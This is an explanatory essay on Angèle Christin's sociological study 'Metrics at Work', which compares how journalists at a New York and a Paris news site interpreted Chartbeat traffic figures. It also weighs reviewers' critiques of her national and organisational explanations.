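# Angèle Christin's "Metrics at Work": how journalists in New York and Paris read their click counts

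## The book, its two newsrooms and the race for traffic that both joined

Angèle Christin's *Metrics at Work* (2020) is a sociological study of two news websites, one in New York and one in Paris, at a time when journalists had begun to see how many people read each of their articles. Christin gives the New York site the pseudonym TheNotebook and the Paris site LaPlace. The sites had similar editorial goals and even similar office furniture, and both tracked readers with the same program, Chartbeat, but their staffs reacted to it in opposite ways. At TheNotebook, editors used the numbers to guide their decisions, while most writers paid little attention to them. At LaPlace, the writers watched the numbers anxiously and the editors avoided relying on them.

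That is puzzling if software has the same effects wherever people adopt it, a view that sociologists call technological determinism. Stiglich (2021), who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, reports that Christin finds this assumption among both critics of data at work, who see a tool of surveillance, and enthusiasts, who see a source of efficiency. Both groups take the power of the numbers for granted, but Christin wanted to find out where that power came from and whether it was the same in New York and Paris.

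Christin earned a doctorate in sociology from Princeton and the École des hautes études en sciences sociales in Paris in 2014, and is now an associate professor of communication at Stanford University. The book grew out of her doctoral thesis, "Clicks or Pulitzers?", and took eight years to write.

Princeton University Press published *Metrics at Work* in June 2020, with a paperback in January 2022. The book has six chapters. Chapter 1 covers the history of how American and French journalists have thought about their readers, and chapter 2 covers how the two websites began. Chapter 3 is about how both sites joined what Christin calls the chase for clicks. Chapter 4 is about what the clicks meant to the people who looked at them, chapter 5 about fast and slow news, and chapter 6 about pay and freelance careers. An appendix, "A Fly on the Screen?", describes the fieldwork.

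### What Chartbeat counted

Audience metrics, or web analytics, measure what readers do on a website. The basic ones are page views, unique visitors and the average time a visitor spends on the site. Someone who opens five articles in a month adds five page views but only one unique visitor. As Bogomazova (2021) explains in *Цифровая лихорадка* ("Digital Rush"), Christin also includes reactions on social media, such as likes, reposts and comments. Journalists tend to call all of this "clicks".

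Several companies sell programs that count clicks. *Web analytics in the workplace* (Christin, 2015) describes how these programs process a website's server data and refresh the results every couple of seconds, so editors know soon after an article goes up whether it is a "flop". Most of the programs also keep a summary for each author, showing how many articles the person has written and how many visitors they draw on average, so the same tool measures staff as well as readers.

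Chartbeat was among the most popular analytics tools. Christin (2014), in *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing*, an article for the journalism site Nieman Lab, reports that more than 3,000 sites in 35 countries used it by August 2014. Its screen shows moving graphs, counters, timers and arrows, and Zilberstein (2021), in *What Does A 'Click' Count For?*, calls the effect mesmerizing. Editors consulted it to decide which stories to move up or down the homepage and which headlines to rewrite. Some described themselves to Christin as "Chartbeat addicts".

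Chartbeat's staff knew that journalists distrusted them and worked to win them over. The Tow Center's *Communicating Deference to Journalistic Judgment*, part of a report on the company, describes a meeting in which an employee told a client, "you already know it intrinsically, but the data confirms it." The design of a newer version of the dashboard served the same purpose. One of the two figures in its top left corner was engaged time, the average time people spend on a page, which is more flattering to a serious writer than a raw count of visits.

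Whichever metric journalists used, it put every article on the same scale. At a print newspaper, nobody could tell whether an opera review had done better than a report from parliament. Christin told Stanford News (2018) that this new ability to compare articles changes the hierarchies between journalists in a newsroom.

### How Christin did the study

The fieldwork ran from 2011 to 2015. Christin originally planned only to interview French journalists, but their answers were so formulaic, Bogomazova reports, that Christin decided to watch them work. She added New York because these journalists kept mentioning one American site, which the book calls TheNotebook. The two newsrooms were therefore not a random sample of each country's press.

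People who work online are awkward to observe because most of what they do happens on a screen. Christin wanted to be close enough to see the screen and still be easy to forget. She shared the journalists' workspace, sitting near one person for an hour, writing notes on what had happened, and then moving to the next desk. She also joined staff at lunch and at conferences, and sat in on some meetings.

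Christin used two other sources as checks. On Twitter, she followed the people she was studying to see what they valued, how well they were doing and which other publications they treated as peers or rivals. She also collected data on the number, length, authorship and subject of the articles the sites published between 2009 and 2015, so that she could compare what journalists told her about their site with what it had published.

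In all, Christin spent about 500 hours in eight publications and interviewed 45 people in the United States and 56 in France, among them journalists, editors, managers, freelancers and bloggers. TheNotebook and LaPlace carry the comparison, and the other six publications appear only now and then. (The 2014 Nieman Lab article has lower figures, more than 400 hours and six publications, because the fieldwork was still under way.)

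Christin's hours of observation matter more than the number of interviews she did. Many writers told her that they did not care about page views, but then almost always checked whether they were on the list of the ten most-read articles. Interviews alone would have missed this. Her report that one newsroom cared more about the numbers than another rests on what people did at their desks as well as on what they told her.

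### The two websites

TheNotebook is the older of the two. In the 1990s an American journalist accepted an offer from a corporate investor, called "Techcorp" in the book, and gathered a team of professionals who liked the web's independence and the chance to try new formats. They modelled the site's design on the prestigious publications they meant to compete with. They first tried to engage readers through comments, but so many were hostile that the editors restricted them and opened a book club instead. The club's witty, conversational manner became the site's trademark. A few years after the launch, TheNotebook offered paid subscriptions, but too few readers subscribed. Part of the staff left, and in 2004 a large media company, "Newspapers Inc.", bought the site.

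LaPlace began later, when four French journalists set out to repeat TheNotebook's success at home. They had no corporate backer like Techcorp and put up most of the starting capital themselves. In the early years the journalists worked for token pay, out of conviction. The site leaned to the left and asked its readers to join the discussion. In 2011 its owners were short of money and sold it to a media company that the book calls Le Groupe Mag.

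Bastin (2021), in *Le public et ses algorithmes*, identifies TheNotebook as Slate and LaPlace as Rue89. By Bastin's account, Slate started in 1996 with experimental funding from Microsoft and went to the Washington Post in the early 2000s, while Rue89 was created by former journalists of the newspaper *Libération* and bought by the magazine *Le Nouvel Observateur* in 2011. Bastin also describes the French site's model of news in three voices, with contributions from journalists, experts and amateurs, whom the site called its "neighbours".

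By the end of the book, TheNotebook was prospering and had added podcasts and a membership plan to its sources of income. LaPlace had passed to another owner again, an even larger French media group. According to Bastin, Rue89 ended up as only a section of the magazine's website.

### Two ways to judge an article

To describe the strain that traffic figures brought into these newsrooms, Christin borrows an idea from the economics of conventions, a French school that studies the standards by which people decide what something is worth. A "mode of evaluation", in this vocabulary, is the whole set of habits of thought, speech and practice with which people sort things and rank them. Christin finds two such modes in web journalism. In editorial evaluation, peers and editors judge an article by its quality and importance. In click-based evaluation, the traffic that an article draws decides its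 worth. The book contrasts them on these points, among others:

| | Editorial evaluation | Click-based evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the format | The news | The audience |
| What counts as success | The approval of colleagues | Content that goes viral |
| Over what time span | A long-term editorial strategy | Analytics in real time |

The historian Robert Darnton, whom Christin quotes, wrote for *The New York Times* in the 1960s and later described the editorial mode well: "We really wrote for one another." Reporters expected their colleagues to be the first to pounce on a story. They thought of readers only in the abstract, and letters to the editor often went unread.

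Bogomazova reads the two modes as the digital form of a conflict older than the web, between news as facts and news as stories, that runs through the book's history of the press. News as facts aims at reliability and a smaller, educated public, while news as stories aims to entertain a large one. Clicks changed this conflict by showing how many readers each article drew. A newspaper's circulation figure described the whole paper, so a reporter could always suppose that readers had bought it for the reporting, which was no longer possible once Chartbeat tracked articles individually.

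The modes do not always conflict. Editors told Christin that high traffic doesn't prove talent, but that talented journalists tend to have high traffic. The conflict arises when the two judgments differ, and the last line of the table suggests why they often would. A publication builds a reputation over years, while the dashboard shows results within hours, and someone has to decide the same day what goes at the top of the homepage.

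### How both sites came to chase clicks

Financial pressure pushed both sites towards the second mode. During the 2000s, competitors filled a niche that had been nearly empty, and TheNotebook's staff were no longer sure whether their rivals were newspapers or other news sites. The financial crisis followed. In a review for the journal *MedieKultur*, Møller Hartley (2020) writes that financial difficulties starting in 2008 led both newsrooms to rely more and more on click-based evaluation. LaPlace was in the worse position, as its sale in 2011 shows.

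News sites that were short of money sought clicks because most of them depended on advertising. Christin wrote in 2015 that a handful of famous titles could make readers pay, but most news sites still relied entirely on advertisements, and their advertising income depended on how many people visited each month. TheNotebook had already tried subscriptions and failed, so to earn more it had to attract more visitors at little cost.

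Both sites responded by publishing more articles, faster. Zilberstein reports that one American editor told Christin the data showed readership rising with output. Each additional article gives readers another page to land on, and a quick article on a subject people are searching for today may reach readers whom a better article published tomorrow would miss.

Search engine optimisation, the practice of choosing headlines and keywords so that a page ranks high in search results, came with this. It created new jobs for people who picked the words and for community managers, who looked after readers on social media. Bastin singles out Christin's account of this labour, a "technical game" in which newsrooms produce their traffic figures as much as they observe them. When an editor moves an article to the top of the homepage, gives it a catchier headline and then sees its numbers climb, the dashboard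 combines readers' interest in the article with the effects of the placement and the headline.

Both sites also opened subsites, which are smaller sites under the main one. A likely motive is that editors hoped analytics would reveal "niches", groups of readers who care about one topic and will come back for it regularly. Christin's 2015 essay describes this hope, but in web newsrooms in general.

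All this required many articles, and neither site could afford to have experienced staff write them. They hired younger journalists, who produced more and, according to Bastin, demanded less in working conditions. They also turned to freelancers and bloggers. In its first years TheNotebook paid freelancers $1,200 for an article, partly to prove itself against print. Later, when it had more staff, the figure fell to around $200, though individual pay varied a good deal. LaPlace paid freelancers 120 euros. Its rule was to pay bloggers and contributing readers nothing, but Bogomazova notes that it did pay some bloggers whose posts drew readers. People who were not professional journalists supplied almost a quarter of what LaPlace published.

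According to the publisher's abstract of chapter 3, *Entering the Chase for Clicks* (2020), the sites arrived at the same editorial and organisational strategies despite their distinct political and editorial identities. Christin explains the race for traffic using the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of the bazaar rather than Shoshana Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism", which treats metrics as an instrument of companies that profit from watching people. In 1978, Geertz described the bazaar as a market where reliable information is scarce and buyers and sellers spend much of their effort searching for it. The comparison suits editors who can see that an article has become popular but can seldom be sure why, and who watch competing sites.

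### Imitation across the Atlantic

Organisations that face this kind of uncertainty often copy one that seems to be doing well. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell called the result "mimetic isomorphism": *isomorphism* because the organisations come to have the same form, and *mimetic* because they imitate others without being forced to by a law or an owner. According to Bogomazova, Christin applies the term to LaPlace. It is a clear case, since its founders said they had an American website in mind before they created their French one.

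The evidence of imitation is less direct for the traffic strategies. Both sites copied methods from the most successful companies in online media, which partly explains why they resembled each other. They also depended on the same kind of advertising and the same search engines, and those pressures might have led both to keyword-laden headlines and unpaid bloggers even if neither had heard of the other. Christin's argument holds under either explanation, because it depends only on the two newsrooms pursuing traffic in much the same way and with the same tool by the early 2010s.

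The copying had been selective from the start, however. LaPlace's founders took their idea of a news website from TheNotebook, but not its treatment of readers. TheNotebook had responded to rude comments by shutting out most of its audience, while LaPlace stayed open to its readers despite receiving rude comments too.

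## What a click meant in New York and in Paris

The two sites also differed in who cared about the traffic figures. *Counting Clicks* (Christin 2018), an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describes TheNotebook's staff journalists as "relatively unconcerned" by metrics and LaPlace's editors as "conflicted" about them.

| | TheNotebook (New York) | LaPlace (Paris) |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | Trusted the figures and moved coverage by them | Were wary of the figures and kept unpopular sections |
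| Staff writers | Treated traffic as management's technical game | Watched Chartbeat closely and felt its ups and downs |

In Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you*, Christin calls her findings paradoxical. American journalism is much more market-driven than French journalism, so one would expect French journalists to be the ones who despise clicks. TheNotebook's editors roughly fit this expectation, but the writers in both cities did not.

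### TheNotebook

According to Bogomazova, TheNotebook's managers had full confidence in the numbers and used them in both editorial and managerial decisions. The Society Pages, a sociology website, adds that the editors often set traffic goals.

This confidence led the editors to choose what the site's arts critics would write about based on readership. Bastin reports that they shifted the culture section towards reviews of television series, which were more likely to draw clicks than opera. Bogomazova gives a harsher account, in which low traffic could be a reason to suspend coverage of a subject altogether, and uses the arts as her example.

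The figures also helped editors win arguments. When a choice affected the site's economic future, Bastin writes, they settled it by pointing to the audience. He compares this with what the historian Theodore Porter called "trust in numbers", where people are less inclined to contest a decision based on a figure because it looks neutral and impersonal. For example, a critic can more easily argue with an editor who finds opera dull than with one who points out that hardly anyone opened the last six opera reviews.

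Most writers seldom talked about metrics at their desks, and they saw traffic as a technical game that editors played because the parent company pressed them to. They asked their peers whether an article was good. Bastin describes a subtle "passive resistance" among the New York journalists, who ignored e-mails about how their articles had performed. This position was comfortable for writers because a flop might cost the site some advertising money but didn't reflect on their ability as journalists.

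### LaPlace

LaPlace's editors preferred to judge their audience by intuition. One editor, whom Zilberstein quotes, told Christin that people who look at Chartbeat all the time make choices that may not suit their publication's identity. An editor who wanted as many clicks as possible would end up running "degrading" articles about celebrities and animals at the expense of political news. Bogomazova notes that LaPlace did not cut its less popular sections, which is consistent with this view.

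The writers called Chartbeat "hell" and used it heavily. Their conversations about the figures brought together people from different sections. They wanted traffic to rise even though they got no extra reward for it. According to The Society Pages, some said high or low numbers affected their moods or their decisions about what to report. Bastin writes that they looked to the dashboard for an "emotional" measure of their worth as public intellectuals.

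The Paris journalists knew that stories about sex or the former president Nicolas Sarkozy reliably drew readers, and they were sometimes cynical about it. They were anxious about their click counts even though they knew that clicks were a poor guide to quality.

One episode fits poorly with the picture of editors who kept their distance from metrics. In *Making Peace with Metrics* (2020), Christin and the media scholar Caitlin Petre quote an e-mail titled "the battle for the audience", which LaPlace's top editors sent to the staff in December 2012. The new parent company had repeatedly asked for more traffic. The editors, who were founders of the site, told the writers that a larger audience was vital and that writers should react faster to breaking news. A second e-mail announced individual meetings about goals and a program that would send each writer a monthly summary of their publications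 with visitor figures.

The staff replied in a collective e-mail that they wanted to be part of the battle, since their jobs depended on it, but they refused quantitative goals and asked the editors not to send anyone individual figures. They called the management's "obsession" with numbers demoralising and counterproductive. Most of them later left. LaPlace had fifteen full-time journalists in 2014 and four in 2018.

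The word "conflicted", from *Counting Clicks*, therefore describes the Paris editors better than "distrustful" does. They disliked letting numbers guide their decisions but did so when the owner insisted. The writers watched Chartbeat of their own accord, yet they objected when management proposed to send them much the same information. They could accept a click as a sign that someone had read them, but found it insulting as a target.

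### What people said and what they did

A writer who is indifferent to clicks and one who only pretends to be will give the same answers in an interview. Christin had a better chance of telling them apart because she interviewed journalists repeatedly after watching them work, and could compare their answers with what she had seen them do.

Even writers who said they didn't care kept up the ritual of checking the "top ten" list. Christin reported this in 2014 as a finding from six publications, without tying it to either of the two main sites, so it can't show that TheNotebook's writers were secretly as anxious as their Paris colleagues. It is still a reason not to take their indifference entirely at face value. *Counting Clicks* describes them as only "relatively" unconcerned, which would be consistent with a New York writer glancing at the list and then going back to work.

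The same article reports that at sites where editors pressed for traffic, some writers produced a clickbait piece every five articles to "reset the scale". This presumably worked because analytics programs report an average for each author. In a hypothetical case, a writer with four serious articles that drew 2,000 visitors each and one silly one that drew 42,000 would average 10,000, and editors would not ask about the other four. Writers at other publications enjoyed competing for traffic and wanted to excel at it. The New York writers also thought of traffic as a game, but they considered it their editors' job to play it.

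Some writers avoided the dashboards on principle. "I don't go there and obsessively look at the stats," one says in Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), adding that the figures were stressful. The article draws on five newsrooms, three in Paris and two in New York, but does not identify which one the writer worked in. It also describes managers who had the dashboard software installed on every employee's computer and encouraged staff to track their stories.

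Christin calls this gap between a tool's intended and actual effects "decoupling". In *Algorithms in practice*, which compares newsrooms with criminal courts, she lists foot-dragging, gaming and open critique among the ways people keep an algorithm from affecting their daily work. Leaving a traffic e-mail unread is an example of foot-dragging, the fifth article of gaming, and LaPlace's collective reply of open critique.

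A writer's standing also mattered. Stiglich points out that journalists who worked in sections their colleagues considered less "serious", or who lacked a regular staff job, constantly needed metrics to prove the worth of their work. Journalists with secure positions in prestigious sections could dismiss the numbers as commercial. The table above describes the typical staff writer in each city, but a freelancer in New York might well have had more reason to watch traffic than a senior reporter in Paris.

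### A number that stands for something else

Christin calls this kind of metric a "contested symbolic object" because people take the number to stand for something larger than a count of visits but disagree about what it stands for. In web journalism, a click can mainly stand for the market, since traffic goes together with advertising revenue, or for reaching the public, since journalists write to be read.

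People at the two sites disagreed about what Chartbeat's count was evidence of, and the data could not settle that, though nobody seems to have disputed what Chartbeat counted. The first of two simpler, competing ideas is that a metric is a neutral measurement. Christin and Petre quote the historian Sarah Igo, for whom numbers carry weight because they are "spare, clear, and direct". But if a metric were only a neutral measurement, two people who looked at the same figure would learn the same thing from it.

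Even within a single newsroom, editors could interpret equal traffic differently. At a New York web magazine that Christin and Petre do not name, a managing editor was delighted by the success of a 10,000-word essay because it showed that readers were really interested. The magazine's homepage editor would not put its enormously popular advice column in the top position because nobody needed it to become an informed citizen. Christin and Petre compare this with the sociologist Viviana Zelizer's work on how people treat the same sum of money differently depending on whether it is a gift or a bribe. The homepage editor's decision also shows that American editors did not always promote whatever drew the most clicks.

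The second view is that metrics are surveillance tools that managers use to discipline their staff. Christin grants that this is partly true. She wrote in 2015 that editors in her wider set of newsrooms considered traffic when deciding whom to hire or promote, and that several sites paid writers by the click.

But surveillance is a poor explanation for what happened at the two main sites. Managers relied on click counts most at TheNotebook, yet writers cared about them most at LaPlace, where editors were reluctant to use them and high traffic earned a writer nothing extra. The Paris writers cared because they thought clicks reflected on them. The battle for the audience also fits this explanation, since the staff rebelled when LaPlace's editors did try to use the numbers to control them.

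Christin thinks metrics spread so widely partly because their vagueness let everybody project their own interests onto them. An advertising department, an editor and a writer can all want the same dashboard for largely unrelated reasons. She also saw limits to the authority of metrics, writing in 2015 that for most journalists the least disputable mark of success was a Pulitzer Prize.

### The readers behind the numbers

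Journalists who disagreed about clicks were also disagreeing about their readers. Journalists cannot see the people who open their articles, so they form a picture of them from data on which articles people clicked on, how long they stayed and which other sites they visit. Christin calls this picture an "algorithmic public".

Journalists at TheNotebook pictured their readers as a market divided into groups with different tastes, and the site could sell each group's attention to advertisers. A public of this kind is a concern for the business side, and writers have no particular reason to want its approval. LaPlace's journalists pictured their readers as one body of citizens whom they had a duty to inform, and they took readers' attention to mean that their work was being heard. They knew that these citizens were also a source of revenue, which is why the Paris view of readers was more troubled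 than the New York one.

Zilberstein illustrates the difference with an article that gets 10,000 clicks. A journalist in New York may see this as a success in the market, but not as a measure of the quality of the writing or the ideas. A journalist in Paris may see it as evidence that they communicated well and taught the public something about a relevant topic.

If the next article gets only 1,000 clicks, the New York journalist has lost the site some money but can still believe the article was excellent. The Paris journalist has failed to reach the public, even if colleagues liked the piece, so a low count can upset a writer even when no bonus depends on it. If the 10,000 clicks went to a story about Sarkozy's private life, the civic reading becomes hard to sustain. A Paris writer is then left with the commercial one, which may explain some of the cynicism.

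Two reviewers think Christin leaves the concept of algorithmic publics underdeveloped. Møller Hartley finds it unclear how these publics change what journalists do, because the analysis points more to the persistence of older habits (path dependency) than to change. She also finds the distinction between "civic" and "segmented" audiences somewhat unclear.

The book's best evidence that these views of the public affected editorial decisions is how the two sites treated unpopular sections. An editor who thinks of readers as separate markets can drop opera because it has fewer readers than television. If readers are instead a single public to whom the site owes important news, low traffic is a poor reason to stop covering a subject. The two sites differed in the way these views would suggest.

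Møller Hartley's objection mostly stands, because this evidence still doesn't show that the pictures of readers caused the decisions. LaPlace's editors might have kept the sections out of professional pride, whatever they imagined about their readers. Christin's records of what the sites published between 2009 and 2015 could show shifts in subject matter, but LaPlace was sold in the middle of that period, and the change of owner could also explain them. The evidence that numbers changed writers' reporting decisions comes partly from the writers' own statements.

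More recent interviews suggest that a journalist's opinion of the numbers affects coverage when the journalist has enough standing to act on it. For *Clickbait Crime News?*, Ben-Menachem (2026) interviewed 58 crime journalists in 40 American newsrooms. Reporters whose work usually did well on the metrics could disregard a weak figure for a particular story, and some kept covering jails even though few readers were interested.

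Zilberstein complains that the book doesn't show what kinds of people journalists imagine their readers to be. She asks what it means for a journalist to know that 40,000 people clicked on an article about a reality-TV show, and how words like "trashy" and "obsessed" relate to stereotypes about gender, race, class and education. She also asks whether journalists see themselves as similar or superior to these readers.

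Christin's material answers the last question in part. Christin and Petre report that editors in their wider set of newsrooms said readers had "shitty" taste, which sounds condescending, but it is unclear which readers those editors had in mind. Click counts don't show a reader's education or class, so any such detail must have come from somewhere else. At LaPlace, it may have come from the readers themselves, who argued in the comments and wrote some of the articles. If so, the Paris picture of an engaged civic public owed less to the analytics than the term "algorithmic public" implies.

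Bastin writes that Christin chose to stop at the question of how well the numbers represent the public, in the political sense of the word, and offers a reason. Christin borrows the idea of "appresentational work", here meaning bringing an absent audience into the middle of the newsroom, from Karin Knorr Cetina and Urs Bruegger, who studied financial traders. She wanted to know how having that audience constantly in front of them affects journalists.

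## Why the two newsrooms differed, and whether the explanation holds

Christin uses the contrast between New York and Paris to argue against technological determinism. Her argument has four steps:

1. Both newsrooms used the same software and pursued traffic with much the same strategies.
2. Their staffs understood the numbers in opposite ways.
3. The difference fits the history of the press in each country and the way each newsroom was run.
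4. So the software does not fix its own effects.

The conclusion needs only the first two statements. If Chartbeat had the same effects everywhere, two similar newsrooms would have reacted alike, but the New York and Paris newsrooms didn't. The third statement explains why they differed, and most of the doubts concern it. In an interview with Park (2021), *Four Questions for Angèle Christin*, Christin attributed the difference to the path journalism had taken in each country and the organisational culture of each newsroom.

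### Two press traditions

For the first cause, Christin relies on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described journalism as a "field", an arena with its own rewards. Journalists can win the esteem of other journalists or commercial success, and the two often conflict. The field is more autonomous when peer esteem counts for more. Møller Hartley notes that American and French journalists came to define this autonomy rather differently, which makes the two countries useful as extreme cases.

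The American popular press was commercial from the start. According to Bogomazova's summary of the book, it took off in the 1830s with the penny papers, which sold sensational stories to a mass readership. Journalism became a respected profession in the first decades of the twentieth century, but advertisers also grew more interested in it. Journalists handled the conflict by separating their work from the business side. Christin and Petre quote the newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer, who wrote in 1904 that the man in the "counting-room" was in business, while a reporter was in a profession. The *Chicago Tribune* later even had its journalists and business staff use different elevators.

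The sociologist Herbert Gans called these divisions "walls of separation" in *Deciding What's News*, his 1979 study of American newsrooms. As Zilberstein describes it, circulation was the marketing department's concern. The separation weakened late in the century, when readership and advertising income declined and newspapers paid for more detailed market research, which showed how much readers liked tabloid stories. Still, by the time Chartbeat arrived, American journalists had spent decades treating audience figures as someone else's job.

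French newspapers multiplied after an 1881 law guaranteed press freedom, but journalism was not clearly separate from literature and politics, and many journalists hoped to get ahead in those fields instead. Corruption scandals after the First World War then damaged the press's reputation. In the second half of the twentieth century, the state stepped in to shield the media from the market and nationalised radio and television. French journalism became more professional in these years, but it regulated itself through representative bodies and did not build an American-style wall between editorial and commercial staff. The state gave up its broadcasting monopoly in the 1980s, and commercialisation followed, though it went less far in the French press than in the American. According to The Society Pages' *Web Journalism, Metrics, and Country Context* (2018), the French government still gives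 news organisations more financial help than the American government does.

French journalists also saw their role differently. Zilberstein writes that since around 1900 they have seen themselves as intellectuals who take part in political debate and guide public opinion. They criticised circulation figures as a form of market pressure but also valued them as a sign that the masses recognised their work.

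This history helps explain the paradox of the Paris writers. A writer in New York could treat a traffic figure as one more commercial number and leave it to the editors. Christin told Stanford News that the American staff cited a professional ethos of editorial excellence, which buffered them from market forces. A writer in Paris had no such separation between editorial and commercial concerns, and the figure seemed to measure the influence on the public that French journalists had long wanted. Decades of protection from the market had also left them with less practice in ignoring market figures.

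The history does not predict all of this, however. Bastin points out that French journalists, too, used to set their civic ambition against commercial pressure and cared only about the judgment of their peers. A civic mission can be a reason to seek popularity or to ignore it, and LaPlace's editors used it as a reason to ignore popularity when they defended political news against celebrity stories. The French tradition therefore explains why people in Paris had mixed feelings about clicks, but Christin needs the second cause to explain why the writers' feelings there differed from the editors'.

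### Two kinds of power

Christin says TheNotebook operated through bureaucratic power and LaPlace through disciplinary power. Under bureaucratic power, a central authority sets clear rules and gives people separate roles. Disciplinary power is an idea from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that people who know they may be watched begin to monitor and correct themselves, so nobody has to give them orders.

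According to Stiglich, every journalist at LaPlace was more or less responsible for working out what counted as a good performance. A live traffic counter is hard to resist in that position because it provides a new measure every few seconds. Writers at TheNotebook needed one less because their editors decided what the site required and monitored traffic as part of their job.

The organisation of the work shows the same contrast. TheNotebook separated "fast" news from "slow" news. Fast news consisted of short, unedited posts that the site expected to bring in clicks. Slow news consisted of investigations and other long pieces that upheld the site's reputation, and colleagues judged them by editorial standards. Journalists who wrote slow news had more prestige, while those who wrote fast news usually worked fixed hours, without some of the benefits their more experienced colleagues had.

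TheNotebook's editors trusted clicks more than the other newsroom's editors did, yet they gave the slow pieces better places on the home page than the fast posts, which drew more visitors. These choices are compatible, because the editors could rely on the fast posts for traffic and judge the slow pieces on other grounds. Speaking to Stanford News, Christin recommended a similar arrangement, a "double newsroom" in which one part produces popular stories that pay for the other part's investigations. She named BuzzFeed among the companies that had tried it.

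LaPlace did not sort its work in this way. It published quick items and longer reports alongside blog posts by activists, experts and politicians, and readers' accounts of their own experiences. Editors as well as journalists wrote news. Zilberstein reports that the staff saw the two ways of judging an article as complementary, because the site wanted both to engage its readers and to educate them. But this gave each writer a harder task than at TheNotebook, because LaPlace had no separate group to produce the traffic and everyone had to satisfy both standards.

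The office layouts were consistent with how the two sites divided up the writing and laid out their pages. TheNotebook's editors and managers had their own rooms, while the writers shared open-plan areas, with desks grouped by job, section and type of news. LaPlace put everybody in one open space, and its informality and creative disorder made Christin's fieldwork harder. Office plans are weak evidence on their own, since a site short of money may choose a single room because it is cheap, but they count for more here because they fit the other differences.

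The distinction between fast and slow news also helps explain why writers with less prestige relied on traffic figures more than their established colleagues did. Stiglich concludes that metrics can widen existing gaps within an organisation as well as gaps between organisations.

### Freelancers and unpaid contributors

Christin finds the same contrast in what the sites paid. At TheNotebook, a freelancer's fee depended on their experience, seniority and age, and on the article's quality, the time it had taken and the traffic it drew. Editors found pay a sensitive subject and didn't discuss rates openly, so departments ended up paying their contributors differently. LaPlace paid the same fee for every article, whoever wrote it, and its staff salaries also fell within a narrow range.

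Editors who set a fee for an article face a choice between rewarding professional skill and rewarding popularity. Bogomazova reports that editors at both sites often avoided the choice by offering several justifications at once, or none. LaPlace's editors had a rule against paying bloggers and a dislike of judging work by clicks, but they set both aside for bloggers who attracted readers.

Prestigious sites could pay so little partly because many freelancers saw writing for them as an essential career step. Freelancers also used Twitter to become known to other journalists, make contacts and find new clients. A large Twitter following can be a sign of both peer recognition and market success, which Bourdieu treats as opposite poles. The choice between esteem and popularity was therefore less stark for freelancers than for staff writers.

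American freelancers promoted themselves as brands and did not see their position as hopeless. French freelancers complained more often of discrimination and thought it morally unacceptable to push their services on people. Christin connects these attitudes to the work of the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot, who distinguish several "worlds", each with its own standard of worth. The Americans justified themselves by the standards of the market world and the French by those of the civic world.

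This seems to clash with Bastin's reading. He thinks daily contact with the numbers led journalists, especially in France, to give up professional standards for a risky strategy of being an "entrepreneur of oneself", a phrase Christin takes from Foucault. The two accounts are compatible if French journalists were willing to measure their readership but not to advertise themselves to buyers.

The freelancers also provide evidence for the first cause. They sell their work to more than one publication, so the way a single newsroom is managed can't easily explain differences between French and American freelancers as groups. Comparing the staff writers at TheNotebook and LaPlace can't separate the effect of country from that of management style, because the two newsrooms differed in both.

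### Can two newsrooms stand for two countries?

Bastin mainly objects that Christin compares French and American journalism from only two cases. He doubts that LaPlace represents France. Its founders came from *Libération*, a newspaper he places on the margins of the French journalistic field. LaPlace also never held a position like that of TheNotebook, which found a lasting readership and kept its editorial identity. He suspects that the results would have been very different if Christin had chosen Mediapart, a French investigative site founded around the same time.

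The French site Mediapart is funded by subscriptions rather than advertising, so its writers might well have cared less about clicks. If Christin had studied it and found that they did, her argument against technological determinism would have been stronger, because she would have had another newsroom where people reacted to traffic figures in their own way. But her explanation based on national traditions would have been weaker, because a site's source of income would have mattered more than its country.

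Christin told Park that comparisons are "good to think with" and help her separate the effects of culture from those of structure. On this view, comparing TheNotebook and LaPlace can show how journalists come to read the same number differently, but the two newsrooms are not a sample for estimating what most French journalists think. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't justify claims about "French journalists" in general, which both Christin and her reviewers sometimes make.

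Powers and Vera Zambrano's *Explaining the Formation of Online News* offers some support for the approach. They studied news startups in French and American cities far from Paris and New York, and also found Bourdieu's theory useful for comparing the two countries. But they examined how such startups form, not how writers respond to clicks.

A more awkward problem is that Christin's own 2014 article for Nieman Lab lists country as just one of several reasons why journalists react differently to metrics. It also lists the site's size, age, finances, editorial line and management style, and the age and career background of its staff. TheNotebook and LaPlace differed on several of these at once.

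The most serious rival explanation is money. Christin wrote in the same article that journalists were especially likely to have conflicted feelings about metrics at publications with high editorial ambitions and unstable finances, which describes LaPlace well. She told Stanford News that French newsrooms face less commercial pressure because the state plays a large part in the media, but that protection hardly applied to LaPlace, which started with little capital and had to be sold by its owners. If money explains the difference, the paradox is smaller, because writers in a newsroom that was running out of money had an obvious reason to worry about traffic.

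Money cannot be the whole explanation. The site's finances should have worried LaPlace's editors at least as much as its writers, because some of the editors were founders who had put their own savings into it. Yet the writers watched Chartbeat, while the editors held back until a new owner demanded more traffic. The writers also described the numbers as a measure of their own worth, which people don't usually do when they are worried about their employer's budget.

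Size is harder to rule out. A newsroom with LaPlace's fifteen full-time journalists has little use for separate ranks of editors, fast writers and slow writers. Some of what Christin calls disciplinary power may be typical of small organisations in any country. Management style hardly competes with her explanation, because it is already half of it.

Comparing a financially secure French site with a struggling American one would have helped to separate these causes. Christin observed six other publications, but she discusses them too rarely for readers to make that comparison. The national explanation is plausible and fits a good deal of detail, but the main comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the country.

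Both newsrooms had the live dashboard, but Paris writers chose to keep it in view, whereas New York writers received e-mails about how their articles had done and could leave them unread. A determinist might also object that the e-mails and the dashboard are different technologies with different effects. Even so, the Paris writers' choice to watch the dashboard supports most of Christin's argument that people decide what part a program plays in their work.

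### What the market changed, and what readers saw

How the two staffs interpreted clicks may also have mattered less than the market did. On this view, the need for advertising income reduced journalists' control over their work in both cities, and their interpretations did little to prevent that.

Much in the book supports this. Both sites published more and faster, hired cheaper staff and used contributors they paid little or nothing, regardless of what their journalists thought a click meant. New York critics who ignored their traffic figures were still affected by them when an editor decided that opera had too few readers. Ignoring the figures protected the critics' self-respect, but they still had no say over what the site covered.

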